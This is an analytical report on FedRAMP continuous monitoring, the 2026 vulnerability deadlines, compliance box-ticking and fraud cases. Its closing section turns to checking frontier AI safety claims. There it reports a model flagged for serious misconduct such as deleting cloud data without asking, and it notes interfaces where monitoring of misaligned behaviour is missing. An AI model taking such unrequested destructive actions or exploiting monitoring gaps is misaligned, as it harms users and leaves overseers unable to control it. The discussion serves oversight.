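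The construct also has ten principles, including automation, reciprocity, training, and "Continuous Monitoring and ATO". Most of them were already in the cATO memo, the 2024 criteria or the reciprocity policy. The main change is in scope, since a cATO is an optional status for factories that qualify, while the construct is supposed to make continuous monitoring normal for every system. The "critical controls" principle may turn out to be the most useful addition, because it treats some controls as more important than others. Carroll wants the department to publish the critical ones so that vendors can prepare before they sign a contract.

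There is little evidence of implementation. Carroll judged in August 2026 that it was too early to assess the construct's effects and expected it to best suit cloud software on established platforms. The Department of War still lists the Risk Management Framework instruction and the 2022 cATO memo in its online policy library, so the construct does not appear to have replaced either. Shery Thomas, a Navy technology official, told GovCIO Media & Research that the biggest hurdle was getting people to stop thinking in terms of a three-year approval.

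To help new vendors, the Army launched Project Gatekeeper, an online platform meant to speed up the approval of commercial software, on October 23, 2026 (Mitchell, 2026). The Army plans to add frontier AI models to its security testing and to let the public sign in with Login.gov, the government's login service. By November 20, it also planned to work with OpenAI on the project (Harper, 2026). A public login could save vendors some of the weeks they now spend getting access to internal portals. Faster testing would help at a later stage, but a vendor would still need an authorizing official with the authority and time to sign the approval.

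## Keeping the approval: monitoring, repair deadlines and changes to the system

The Defense Department can take away a cATO and leave the ordinary ATO in place, so the software keeps running. FedRAMP's last resort is less targeted, because revoking a cloud service's certification affects every agency that uses the service. To keep the certification, a provider has to monitor the service, repair the flaws it finds and tell agencies about changes. FedRAMP rewrote these requirements in 2026, and the rules about flaws become mandatory on December 7.

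### Monthly scans and fixed deadlines

For years, most Rev5 providers have scanned their services every month for known flaws, updated the POA&M with new findings and repair dates, and reported the results to their agency customers. An assessor returns once a year. FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* sets out the steps of that visit, which include updating the documents, testing the incident plans and briefing agencies on what the assessor will examine.

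Knox Systems' *Continuous Monitoring in FedRAMP*, a vendor's guide, gives the old repair deadlines as 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 90 days for moderate ones. A serious flaw that appeared just after a monthly scan could stay open for about two months without anyone breaking a rule. The deadline was the same for a flaw on the public login page as for an equally severe one on a machine that outsiders couldn't reach.

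FedRAMP (2026) now calls this monthly process insufficient. Its new rules mostly use the word "persistent", and its definitions refer to the "historical misuse" of "continuous" in federal security policy.

### How a provider loses its certification

Under FedRAMP's *ConMon Performance Management*, the agencies that use a service act first when its provider falls short. An authorizing official can request a detailed finding review, in which the provider explains the cause of a deficiency and how it will fix it. If the provider misses the agreed date, the official can demand a corrective action plan with a root-cause analysis and a formal schedule. If that fails too, the official can suspend or revoke the agency's ATO.

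Knox gives scans without a login as an example of a trigger. A scanner has to log in to a machine to see most of its flaws. If 10% or more of a provider's results come from scans without a login, the provider faces a detailed finding review. A second occurrence within six months leads to a corrective action plan.

FedRAMP has had written rules for this since 2015. According to the revision history in its *Continuous Monitoring Performance Management Guide* (2023), in 2016 it added the corrective action plan for repeated failures to deliver proper scans, and in 2018 it added the fuller escalation process. Nobody seems to have published how often agencies used any of these steps. That may become easier to find out, because in July 2026 FedRAMP added an "In Remediation" status, a marker for corrective action plans and a history of events to its public marketplace's product pages.

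Escalation by agencies only works if a service has agency customers. When a certified service loses them all, FedRAMP adds a warning to the service's marketplace page that no federal body is monitoring it, as FedRAMP's *What happens if a cloud service offering (CSO) loses its agency customers?* explains.

The best-documented threat of revocation concerned providers that did not answer email. In 2025, FedRAMP tried to contact providers about an emergency directive from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, but many messages never got through because providers had neglected their inboxes and ticketing systems. FedRAMP then required every provider to maintain a working security inbox and began testing these inboxes each quarter. It phased in the penalties for Rev5 services, starting with public notice in March 2026,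 then adding removal from the marketplace in May and a three-month ban on relisting in July.

80% of services responded to the first test, in March, according to FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026). Of the 446 at the Moderate level, 77% responded, so about 100 didn't. By the third test, in July, 652 services responded, which FedRAMP (2026) reports as 99%, and ten failed. FedRAMP had emailed those ten five times, looked for other contacts and asked their agency customers for help. It then published their names, which included a Forcepoint security product and business software from Accenture Federal Services. They had until August 4 to submit a corrective action plan or lose their certification the next day. None of the public notices FedRAMP had listed by mid-November covered what happened to them.

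The July test was the first with immediate consequences, which probably helped, but providers had also had two earlier rounds to fix their inboxes. A regulator can easily judge a missing reply because there is nothing technical to argue about. Revocation would be much harder in a dispute like the one over GCC High.

### The directive that moved the deadline

FedRAMP had planned to make its new vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws first and let the others wait. The directive ranks a flaw by whether

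- the affected machine is publicly exposed,
- attackers are already known to have exploited it,
- they could automate the whole attack, and
- a successful attack gives them total control of the machine or only partial control.

Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives repair deadlines of 3 to 60 days, though the least urgent flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. In the most urgent cases, an agency also has to check whether an attacker got in before the repair, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

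The directive is partly a response to AI, which helps researchers and attackers find flaws and shortens the time between discovery and attack. Defenders were already falling behind on repairs. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon's finding that organizations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full repair was 43 days.

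People disagree about whether agencies can meet the three-day deadline. CISA found that at one large agency only 1% of flaws would have that deadline, and 60% could wait for an upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep up. CISA's figures come from a single agency, so they don't settle the disagreement.

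The directive binds agencies directly and contractors only through their contracts. FedRAMP responded within a week by bringing its own date forward to December 7, 2026, the day the agencies' new deadlines take effect. Lunato and Hughes, two security specialists writing for Knox, remark that FedRAMP had promised to make this change slowly and gently. A provider that isn't ready can keep its certification until March 7, 2027 under a corrective action plan, and FedRAMP will tell all agencies about the plan. FedRAMP says that after that date it will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow the rules. FedRAMP will ask providers about their progress in the next inbox test, so in early December nobody outside FedRAMP can say how many revocations are likely.

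### Three questions about each flaw

Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), a provider must answer three questions about every flaw it detects.

A vulnerability is **likely exploitable** if a likely attacker could reach it and, knowing about it, would probably gain access or do harm. FedRAMP defines "likely" as "a reasonable degree of probability based on context", which leaves a lot of room for judgment.

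A flaw is **internet-reachable** if harmful data from the internet could trigger it, even if the machine has no internet connection of its own. For example, a flaw in an internal database can be reachable if a public web form passes text to the database.

**How badly could it affect agencies?** The provider picks a rating from N1 to N5.

| Rating | Expected effect of an attack |
| --- | --- |
| N1 | Minimal, such as slower performance for some users |
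| N2 | Narrow, such as a leak of an extremely limited amount of data |
| N3 | Disruptive for one agency, such as a leak of large amounts of its data |
| N4 | Debilitating for one agency, or disruptive for several |
| N5 | Debilitating for several agencies |

"Debilitating" means that most users lose the service or that an attacker compromises most of the federal data in it. A preview version of the rules from October 2026 adds an N0 for flaws that are extremely unlikely to harm any agency, but FedRAMP does not appear to have put it into force yet.

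The provider must also assume that attackers can automate an attack unless it has evidence that they can't. FedRAMP counts any flaw as likely exploitable if an automated system can exploit it over the internet without logging in, so the provider needs evidence before it can dismiss such a flaw as too laborious to attack. It has more discretion over flaws behind a login.

The answers determine how soon the provider should reduce the danger. These are the times for Class C, counted from the end of the evaluation.

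| Impact | Exploitable and reachable | Exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N5 | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| N4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| N3 | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| N2 | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

N1 flaws have no set time, and the provider deals with them during routine work as it sees fit.

### One flaw at Class C

Suppose several agencies use a service that converts documents into PDFs. Staff log in and upload a file, and a server inside the network converts it. A scan finds a flaw in the conversion software. A specially crafted file could let its sender run commands on that server and read large amounts of several agencies' data, which makes the flaw an N4. The server has no internet connection, but the files come from the internet, so the flaw is internet-reachable.

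| Day | What happens | Status afterwards | Next step due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A scan finds the flaw | Not yet evaluated | Evaluation by day 5 |
| 5 | The provider completes its evaluation | N4, exploitable, reachable | Reduction by day 9 |
| 7 | A new filter rejects crafted files before they get to the server | N4, exploitable, not reachable | Reduction by day 13 |
| 12 | Engineers restrict the server so that it can read only the file it is converting | N2, exploitable, not reachable | Reduction by day 133 |
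| 40 | The software's maker releases a fix, and the provider installs it | Repaired | None |

The last column counts every period from day 5. FedRAMP's rule doesn't specify whether a new evaluation restarts the count. If it does, the later dates are delayed by a few days.

The provider had four days to make the flaw less dangerous, which is often possible before a fix exists, but it didn't have to repair the flaw in that time. The filter works against attacks from the internet, but someone who has already broken into the network could still send the server a bad file, so the flaw stays on the list. This seems better than the old 30-day rule, under which a provider could leave the flaw fully exposed while it waited for a patch.

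FedRAMP also recommends that Class C providers treat an exploitable and reachable flaw rated N4 or N5 as a reportable incident, even if nobody has attacked. For the PDF service, this would mean sending incident reports from day 5 until the filter is in place.

Suppose the engineer instead decides on day 5 that the flaw is "not likely exploitable", because only government staff can upload files and they are unlikely to attack their own agency. The first reduction is then due after 64 days instead of 4, on day 69 instead of day 9. The provider needs no filter in the meantime and sends no incident reports. This 16-fold increase is the largest jump in any row of the Class C table. Lowering the impact from N4 to N2 would have extended the deadline only to 48 days if the flaw were still rated exploitable and reachable.

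The engineer's reasoning is plausible but weak, since an attacker could steal a staff member's password or email them a malicious file to upload. Yet the provider makes this judgment itself, and a lenient judgment saves it work. FedRAMP allows this because, it says, most flaws that scanners find are unlikely to be exploitable in practice, and no central office could evaluate them all. It warns that reckless or deliberate misjudgments will count against a provider's certification, but it expects them to be discovered when an attacker exploits the flaw.

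### What is mandatory and what is recommended

The new rules are mandatory as a set, but many are worded as recommendations. A provider must answer the three questions and must report on its flaws at least once a month. It only "should" finish the evaluation within five days and meet the repair times. In its June notice, FedRAMP nevertheless calls these time limits "maximum timeframes" and urges providers to be much faster.

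A provider that misses a date must still report the flaw as "overdue" and explain why. The pressure on the provider therefore comes mainly from disclosure, which depends on somebody reading the report. The only strict time limit for an individual flaw is 192 days after evaluation. If the provider has not repaired the flaw or made its risk negligible by then, or does not expect to, it must list the flaw as an "accepted vulnerability" and say why.

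The word "accepted" is unfortunate because, in the Risk Management Framework, only an authorizing official can accept risk. Here the provider labels a flaw accepted, and a flaw can get that label simply because time has passed. The agency then bears the risk for as long as it uses the service.

According to the compliance vendor Ignyte, FedRAMP has eliminated the provider's POA&M and replaced it with the list of accepted vulnerabilities. Ignyte argues that POA&Ms had often become a formality for risks that nobody would ever fix, and that agencies used them to avoid responsibility. Agencies should still keep their own POA&Ms for provider flaws that affect them. FedRAMP's *How should cloud service providers transition from the traditional POA&M process* advises providers to tell their agencies before they switch, but not to email FedRAMP about it.

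A breakdown in the checking process also counts as a vulnerability, but it isn't obvious how to rate one. Suppose the scanner in the PDF example had stopped running three weeks earlier. Nobody can break in through a scanner that is switched off, so a provider might call the failure not likely exploitable and take months to fix it. A stricter reading would make the failure at least an N4. FedRAMP tells providers in its definitions to treat an unknown effect on customers as debilitating until proven otherwise, and a provider doesn't know what its scanner missed. FedRAMP does not say which reading it intends, and an example in the rules would help.

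### Who reads the reports

Besides the monthly report on flaws, the provider of a Class C service should offer agencies the recent history as data that software can retrieve, updated at least every 14 days. Every three months, the provider also issues an ongoing certification report covering accepted vulnerabilities, major changes and incidents, and hosts a meeting for its agency customers. The rules on these quarterly duties take effect for existing services on January 1, 2027, but FedRAMP lets providers wait to comply until their first independent assessment that starts after that date.

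Agencies "should" read the monthly reports at reasonable intervals. To reduce the burden, FedRAMP suggests that they normally look only at overdue and accepted vulnerabilities rated N3 or higher. This is sensible advice for an office with few staff and many cloud services, but it can delay the agency's review of the provider's most generous judgments. In the PDF example, if the provider judges the flaw not likely exploitable, the flaw does not become overdue until day 69, and an agency that follows the advice has no reason to look at it before then.

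An agency could correct for this with little effort. The provider has to report its answers to all three questions, so a short program could list every flaw rated N4 or N5 that the provider considers not likely exploitable, and agency staff could question a few of those judgments each month. The agency could also compare providers and call one that dismisses 95% of its serious flaws when similar services dismiss 70%.

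Agencies probably don't have the people to make that call. ProPublica found that many lack the staff even for a thorough first review. FedRAMP can't do the reading for them either. Sources told MeriTalk that the program had relied on about 80 contractors, all of whom would soon be gone as their contracts expired, leaving about 18 full-time employees. MeriTalk's *Program Shrinking to Core Feds, Monitoring Meetings Canceled* also reported that the monitoring meetings had stopped. FedRAMP has grown slightly since then, but not nearly enough to replace the contractors.

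FedRAMP tests every quarter whether providers answer its messages, and threatens to revoke the certification of those that don't. But there seems to be no comparable test for agencies. Providers share their reports through online repositories called trust centers, so a simple first step would be to log which agencies open each report.

### From asking permission to giving notice

A certified service keeps changing as its provider makes repairs and adds features. FedRAMP requires a Rev5 provider to analyze how a change will affect security before making it. For a significant change, meaning one likely to substantively affect security or privacy, the provider traditionally had to file a significant change request and give 30 days' notice. In February 2026, FedRAMP introduced notifications as an optional alternative, and the 2026 rules build on them.

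Under the new system, the provider first sorts each significant change by kind, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

| Kind of change | What it covers | Notice to FedRAMP and agencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine recurring | Changes that regularly recur in operations, such as patches | None |
| Adaptive | One-off changes without substantive new security risks | Within 10 business days after finishing |
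| Transformative | Changes whose risks someone must assess in depth, typically major new features | 30 and 10 business days before starting, then 5 after finishing and 5 after validation |

For a transformative change, the provider must also publish updated service documentation within 30 business days of finishing.

Security patches benefit most, because a provider can now install a routine fix without telling anyone. Large changes may have become slower, because the new notice period is 30 business days, or six weeks, and the old 30 days may have been calendar days.

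The provider again decides how to classify each change, and this determines when agencies hear about it. They are told about a transformative change six weeks before it starts, but about an adaptive one up to two weeks after it is finished. The provider has to explain its choice in the notification, so an agency can at least object to an adaptive label. Agencies aren't notified of changes labeled routine, so they can't object to them.

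Changes to AI services will be hard to sort into these categories. A company that replaces the language model behind its product every month could argue that this is a routine recurring change. The servers, logins and encryption would stay the same, and most of the Key Security Indicators would still pass. But the new model might be much easier to trick into revealing a user's files, a risk that someone should assess in depth.

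A provider can't give advance notice of drift, meaning unplanned changes that move a system away from its assessed state, so the regular checks have to find it.

### What still forces a new assessment

Providers give notice of changes instead of asking permission, so agencies no longer approve or reject each one. An agency that dislikes a transformative change can use the six-week notice period to question the provider, restrict its own use of the service or, in the extreme case, prepare to withdraw its ATO.

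Fewer situations now require an outside assessor. A provider still needs an independent assessment every year, and also when it wants to move to a different class, for example from B to C. Transformative changes by definition require an in-depth risk assessment, but the provider can have its own staff do it and report the outcome. The rules only encourage the provider to have an independent assessor review the plans beforehand. If a service stays in its class and its provider uses no outside help, a major new feature released just after the annual assessment can run for most of a year before an independent assessor examines it.

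## How automated compliance turns into box-ticking, and how to tell

Between annual assessments, agencies depend on a cloud provider's own checks and reports, which can all look fine while the service is insecure. Critics call it box-ticking when an organization does what a requirement literally asks but in a way that adds little security. This can happen without any dishonesty, and automation can make it worse because software can complete thousands of these superficial checks a day.

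### What full compliance leaves open

*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examined what could still go wrong in an organization that followed a security standard perfectly. Six researchers divided up three US standards, which cover tax data, payment cards and the electric grid. They read them line by line and recorded every requirement that could lead to poor security if carried out as written. Four experts then reviewed a selection of these requirements. Two were New York City compliance officials whose organization must meet the tax standard, and two had audited other organizations against the card and grid standards.

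| Standard | What it protects | Controls | Flaws found | Flaws per 100 controls | Confirmed by experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRS Publication 1075 | Federal tax data | 309 | 81 | 26 | 17 of 20 reviewed |
| PCI DSS | Credit card data | 851 | 46 | 5 | 18 of 20 reviewed |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | The power grid | 79 | 21 | 27 | 1 of 9 reviewed |

Some of the 148 flaws are missing steps. For example, the tax standard explains how to restore a backup after a break-in but doesn't require anyone to check that the backup is clean, so technicians could let the intruder back in. Other flaws are outdated rules, such as requiring people to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write the new ones down.

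The experts confirmed 36 of the 49 flaws they reviewed, called 10 plausible and rejected three. Only one of the 36 came from the grid standard. That standard's reviewer had helped write it and said that related documents cover many of its gaps. The selection favored the most serious flaws, so the verdicts can't be generalized to all 148 flaws. "Confirmed" means that an expert had seen the problem in practice, which doesn't show that it caused a breach.

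There is less evidence on whether compliant organizations suffer fewer breaches. Stevens and colleagues mention the retailer Target, which auditors certified under the credit card standard in September 2013, two months before a large theft of data, but one case can't establish the average effect. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) compared US hospitals that had attested to meeting a federal standard for electronic records with similar hospitals that had not. The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first but did not improve further the next year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and fell later. The first result is consistent with hospitals making an effort to qualify and then relaxing, and the early rise in accidental breaches may partly reflect better reporting.

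Any such comparison is difficult, since a certified company may have few breaches because of security measures that no auditor asked for. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes how organizations add their own measures to fill the gaps they see in a standard.

Flawed standards can also be hard to correct. The researchers tried nine times in three months to tell the IRS what they had found and received only automated replies. The credit card council and FedRAMP have done better. The council fixed one of the flaws in the next version of its standard, and after its first 20x pilot FedRAMP published proposed changes to indicators that had been "ineffective, unclear, or insufficient".

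### Reports without tests

In the proposal that introduced Key Security Indicators, FedRAMP complained that people in its field had automated the documents but not the assessment. The federal government's largest monitoring program shows that even the documents are hard to automate well.

The Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) program dates from 2012 and will cost an estimated $10 billion through 2031. Its tools list the devices on an agency's network and compare their settings with a benchmark. The results go to a dashboard at the agency and from there to a federal one at CISA. For *Cybersecurity* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed 23 civilian agencies that use the program.

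| What agencies reported | Agencies, out of 23 |
| --- | --- |
| CDM helped reduce their exposure to attack | 22 |
| It improved their response to incidents | 14 |
| They had problems with combining data or with its quality | 20 |
| They had problems with hardware inventories, such as duplicates | 16 |
| They had not fully implemented the network security and data protection parts | 21 |

One of CDM's goals was to automate the security reports that agencies must file by law. Four agencies said CDM had helped. Seven said they had to correct the data by hand, and three of those had to do so every time.

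GAO concluded that CDM was meeting its goal of reducing exposure. The 22 favorable answers are encouraging, but they are the opinions of the officials who run the program in their agencies, and GAO did not compare break-ins before and after CDM. FedScoop reported that, as of March 2020, the internal dashboard at the Department of Homeland Security, which created CDM, showed less than half of the required data on the department's equipment. GAO made four recommendations in 2025, including that the department set milestones for fixing the data, and still listed all four as open in May 2026.

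### Checking what is easy to reach

The State Department's iPost, one of the first federal monitoring dashboards, gave every embassy and office a letter grade for security, updated daily. According to GAO's *Information Security* (2011), iPost scored only computers running Windows, although the department's main unclassified network also had about 5,000 routers and switches. An office could earn a good grade even if its routers were badly configured. The department also couldn't show how far its scores reflected the threats it faced.

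A team that automates its checks tends to start with whatever its tools can already read. This becomes a problem when people treat the resulting score as a grade for the whole system.

An organization can also keep systems that would be hard to bring into compliance outside the scope of the rules. The 2016 version of the credit card standard applied only to the section of a company's network that held card data. A company could pass with no security on neighboring sections, and an attacker who broke into one of those could try to reach the card data from there. This was the flaw that the credit card council fixed. Stevens and colleagues cite earlier research on organizations that rebuilt their networks to reduce what auditors would examine. This can be good practice, because a small, isolated section is easier to defend, but it helps only if the isolation works.

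The tax standard allowed an organization to drop the protections if it replaced data from the IRS with exactly the same data from another source.

Penalties can make organizations less likely to look for problems. Two of the credit card standard's audit checks applied only if the company had a particular safeguard, such as automated monitoring for rogue wireless devices, so a company without the safeguard could not fail them. Grid operators can face fines of up to $1 million a day, even for violations they report themselves. The grid expert in the study thought this discouraged operators from searching for violations and proposed ending fines for those they self-report.

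### Findings that nobody fixes

Under the tax standard, the strictest penalty for an agency that broke the rules was losing its access to tax data. But the agency could apply for a waiver that extended its access for six months, and the standard didn't limit the number of waivers. The credit card standard required companies to fix the problems a penetration test found, but it didn't set a deadline or specify who should fix them. An assessor told the researchers that companies often put off the repairs, then assigned one or two people to work on them full-time for the last 30 to 40 days before an inspection.

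FedRAMP requires a provider to explain any flaw it hasn't repaired within 192 days, but a lenient judgment can still extend an earlier deadline from 4 days to 64.

Repairs also stall when the people responsible for compliance don't control the system. Twelve years after the iPost audit, GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) found that the State Department had documented a risk management program that met federal requirements but had not fully put it into practice. The department still had 23,689 pieces of hardware past their end of life, the point at which a manufacturer normally stops issuing security fixes. Some operating systems had passed that point more than 13 years earlier. GAO blamed many of the problems on how the department divided responsibility. The chief information officer set the standards, but individual bureaus bought much of their own equipment and ran many of their own systems.

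New York City's cyber command did this better, which one of its compliance officials credited to a change control board that reviews every request to modify a system. If the board approves, a trusted administrator both makes the change and records it in the system's approved configuration.

### Signs an outsider could look for

An agency or journalist can't log in to a provider's servers but may see its reports, its daily figures and perhaps a few records. The signs below might help them recognize box-ticking from that material. Those marked "inference" are the author's own, and nobody seems to have tested whether any of the signs predicts a break-in.

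| Possible problem | Sign | Harmless explanation | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software produces reports without testing the system | The provider plants a harmless fault and regenerates its report, and the result doesn't change | The fault was outside what the report covers | Inference |
| The checks cover only easy targets | Pass rates never fall, even after major changes | Tests before release catch the faults | Inference |
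| The boundary leaves out awkward parts | Machines on the cloud bill are missing from the inventory | They are test machines without customer data | Adapted from Stevens and colleagues, who recommend linking inventories to purchasing |
| The provider defers findings indefinitely | It accepts a growing share of each month's new findings | It has started looking for minor flaws it used to miss | Inference |
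| The provider works for the audit | Repairs cluster in the weeks before an assessment | It schedules maintenance for that time of year | The credit card assessor's account |
| Compliance staff and engineers work separately | Nobody can name the person who repairs a failed check | A team has just changed hands | GAO advised State to name these people |

The planted-fault test needs the provider's cooperation, but it shouldn't be hard to run, because FedRAMP's first 20x pilot required packages in a format that providers could regenerate on demand.

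Pass rates are easier to examine because Class C providers have to supply daily figures. Suppose each of the 46 Key Security Indicators has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day, independently of the others. The chance of a month without any failures is then about 25%, so a perfect month means little. The chance of a perfect year is about 1 in 20 million. Real failures tend to come in groups, which makes a perfect year more likely than that, but a perfect year would still be a reason to ask how the provider knows its checks can fail.

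The inventory has to be compared with the bill machine by machine, because duplicate entries can hide missing machines when only the totals are compared. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020) reports that tools at one of the three agencies examined gave at least two identifiers to about 40% of the agency's hardware. If a provider pays for 1,400 machines but lists only 1,000 of them, 400 of them twice, the inventory has 1,400 entries and matches the bill even though 400 machines are missing.

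The share of accepted findings can also mislead when it is measured from the list of open flaws. Suppose a provider discovers 100 flaws every month, repairs 95 immediately and accepts the other five permanently. After a year, the list contains 60 accepted flaws and almost nothing else. An agency that looked only at this list would conclude that the provider accepts nearly every flaw it finds, although it repairs 95% of them. The table therefore refers to each month's new findings.

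### False claims

Some organizations go beyond box-ticking and falsely claim to have met requirements. The Justice Department can pursue government contractors who do this under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover money from those who lie to get paid. In 2021 it began a program specifically for cybersecurity cases.

In March 2025, the department announced that MORSECORP, a defense contractor, would pay $4.6 million. The company had reported a security score of 104 in January 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142, but the company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

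Georgia Tech's research arm paid $875,000 later that year to settle a suit over a reported score of 98. The government alleged that the score described a "fictitious" computing environment. If true, that would be the extreme case of choosing a convenient boundary, but the settlement did not determine liability. Both cases began with whistleblower suits, so it took insiders to expose scores that had looked normal in a government database.

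In a December 2025 criminal case involving FedRAMP, prosecutors charged a former senior manager at a government contractor with misrepresenting the security of a cloud platform and telling colleagues to hide its real condition from outside assessors during tests and demonstrations. If the charge is right, the assessors saw a staged system. Checks that run every three days would make such staging harder, because staff would have to keep it up all year or falsify the data.

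Automated compliance can also become box-ticking. Delve, a startup valued at $300 million, sold software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other security certifications. In 2026, someone using the name DeepDelver accused it of fraud. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) describes DeepDelver as a former client, while Corporate Compliance Insights describes a group of former customers. Working from a leaked spreadsheet, DeepDelver claimed that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors. According to The Tech, DeepDelver also alleged that Delve hosted public pages listing security measures its clients had never put in place.

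Delve denies all this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that Delve doesn't issue reports, since independent licensed auditors test the controls and sign the final version. It attributes the similar wording to common standards and the auditors' templates, and says that the pre-filled board minutes and policies are only starting points for customers to edit. The Tech reports that the founders called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign" and that the startup accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory.

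Templates could explain much of the repeated text, including repeated mistakes, but not identical test results for companies with different systems. Delve says customers receive a draft report to edit before the auditors independently test the controls. That is harmless if the draft only describes the company, but Corporate Compliance Insights reports that the accusers found drafts with conclusions and test procedures already written. Someone with access to the auditors' working papers could settle this by checking whether the testing or the conclusions came first.

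IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that customers who relied on flawed certificates may be held liable. A customer that receives compliance reports from several suppliers can at least compare them, and ask questions if two unrelated suppliers describe their security in the same odd sentences.

### In defense of crude checks

Defenders of automated compliance can accept most of these cases and still think the critics have the wrong priorities. Most attackers don't need sophisticated methods. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2023 estimates that basic measures, such as multi-factor login and prompt updates, protect against 99% of attacks. Microsoft sells such measures, and its figure presumably counts a crude automated attempt the same as a skilled break-in, but it is widely accepted that basic measures stop most attacks. An organization that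 hasn't installed its updates will benefit more from a program that reminds it every day than from a sophisticated assessment it never carries out.

The State Department made this argument about iPost. Nextgov's *State defends security system against GAO* (2011) reports that the department scanned its computers every 24 to 72 hours, up from once every three years. John Streufert, its chief information security officer, told Congress in 2010 that measured risk had fallen by about 90% in the first year. The department's chief financial officer called securing every area at once "impossible and impracticable", according to Nextgov's *GAO raps State's computer security monitoring program* (2011).

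The 90% figure warrants some caution because the department designed the score itself and applied it only to Windows machines. But despite its criticisms, GAO agreed that iPost had improved security and given officials a reason to fix problems. More than half of the 40 staff who answered GAO's survey found the scores useful for deciding what to fix first.

Automation can also correct a weakness in human audits. The credit card standard told assessors to look for improperly stored card numbers on a sample of machines. Stevens and colleagues recommended using software to search every machine, which it could do easily because card numbers have a fixed format.

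I agree with the defenders that the State Department was right to scan its Windows computers first instead of waiting until it could scan everything. But that doesn't justify giving an entire embassy a grade that ignored its routers. The department could easily have printed "Windows computers only" next to the letter grade, so that its managers would have known what they still had to check some other way.

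## Which evidence about frontier AI safety a machine can check

A frontier AI developer could run automated checks every few days, as cloud providers on the 20x path do, but the checks would cover only some of its safety claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) helps show which ones. OpenAI released the card in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its safety framework. The card combines facts about what the company did, measurements of how the model behaved, and judgments about what the measurements mean.

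| Claim in the system card | Kind of evidence | What a program could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company encrypts saved versions of the model and restricts access to them | Fact | Storage settings and access lists |
| Monitoring covers all internal work in which the model uses tools | Fact | Whether every running job appears in the monitor's log |
| The model has to pass alignment tests before staff can use it widely | Fact | Whether a passing result exists for this exact version |
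| With safeguards on, the model refused 82.9% of the biology requests that outside testers wanted it to refuse | Measurement | The score and its margin of error, by running the test again |
| A score of 0.60 on a protein test would be a warning sign | Judgment | Only whether someone recorded a reason for the number |
| Good conduct in the tests is some evidence of good conduct elsewhere | Judgment | Almost nothing |

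### Facts about the company's own systems

Software can usually look up the facts the same way it looks up the settings behind a security control. For example, OpenAI's Daybreak Blue program gives vetted security specialists fewer restrictions, but individual members must first turn on stronger account security. The earlier rule for administrators' login methods would need few changes to check these members too.

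A program could also check whether outside testers examined the same version of a model that was released, though this takes more preparation. Developers save many versions during training, and testers often receive an early one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined a "near-final" version of Astra. A program could compare digital fingerprints of the tested and released versions and report any difference, but a person would have to decide whether the difference matters.

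Monitoring coverage is worth checking because people can easily overlook exceptions. OpenAI monitors Astra's external use for misaligned behavior, meaning actions outside what the user intended, but not on Chat Completions, a developer interface where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. On another interface, some requests can trigger an alert, but the system can't pause the conversation automatically. A query that listed every interface and its monitoring would show these gaps each time it ran, and would include a new interface before anyone had documented it.

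The card's history suggests that such checks would find errors. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the tests. If someone has written down the approved settings, a program could reject any result produced with different ones.

Outsiders can't run these queries yet. An agency can retrieve a 20x provider's daily results, while a reader of the system card has only the company's description of its encryption and monitoring. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a pilot certification under 20x, but the Key Security Indicators cover the cloud service, not the model's behavior.

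### Measurements and their margin of error

OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If the tasks are independent, the 95% interval for the rate of flagged tasks is roughly 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra and 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement, although both figures depend on what the monitor detects.

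Measurements are much weaker at showing that something almost never happens. Suppose a model goes through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that rate would mean 100,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the trials can't rule out 100,000.

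| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Daily failures this allows at 100 million uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 1 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 15,000 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

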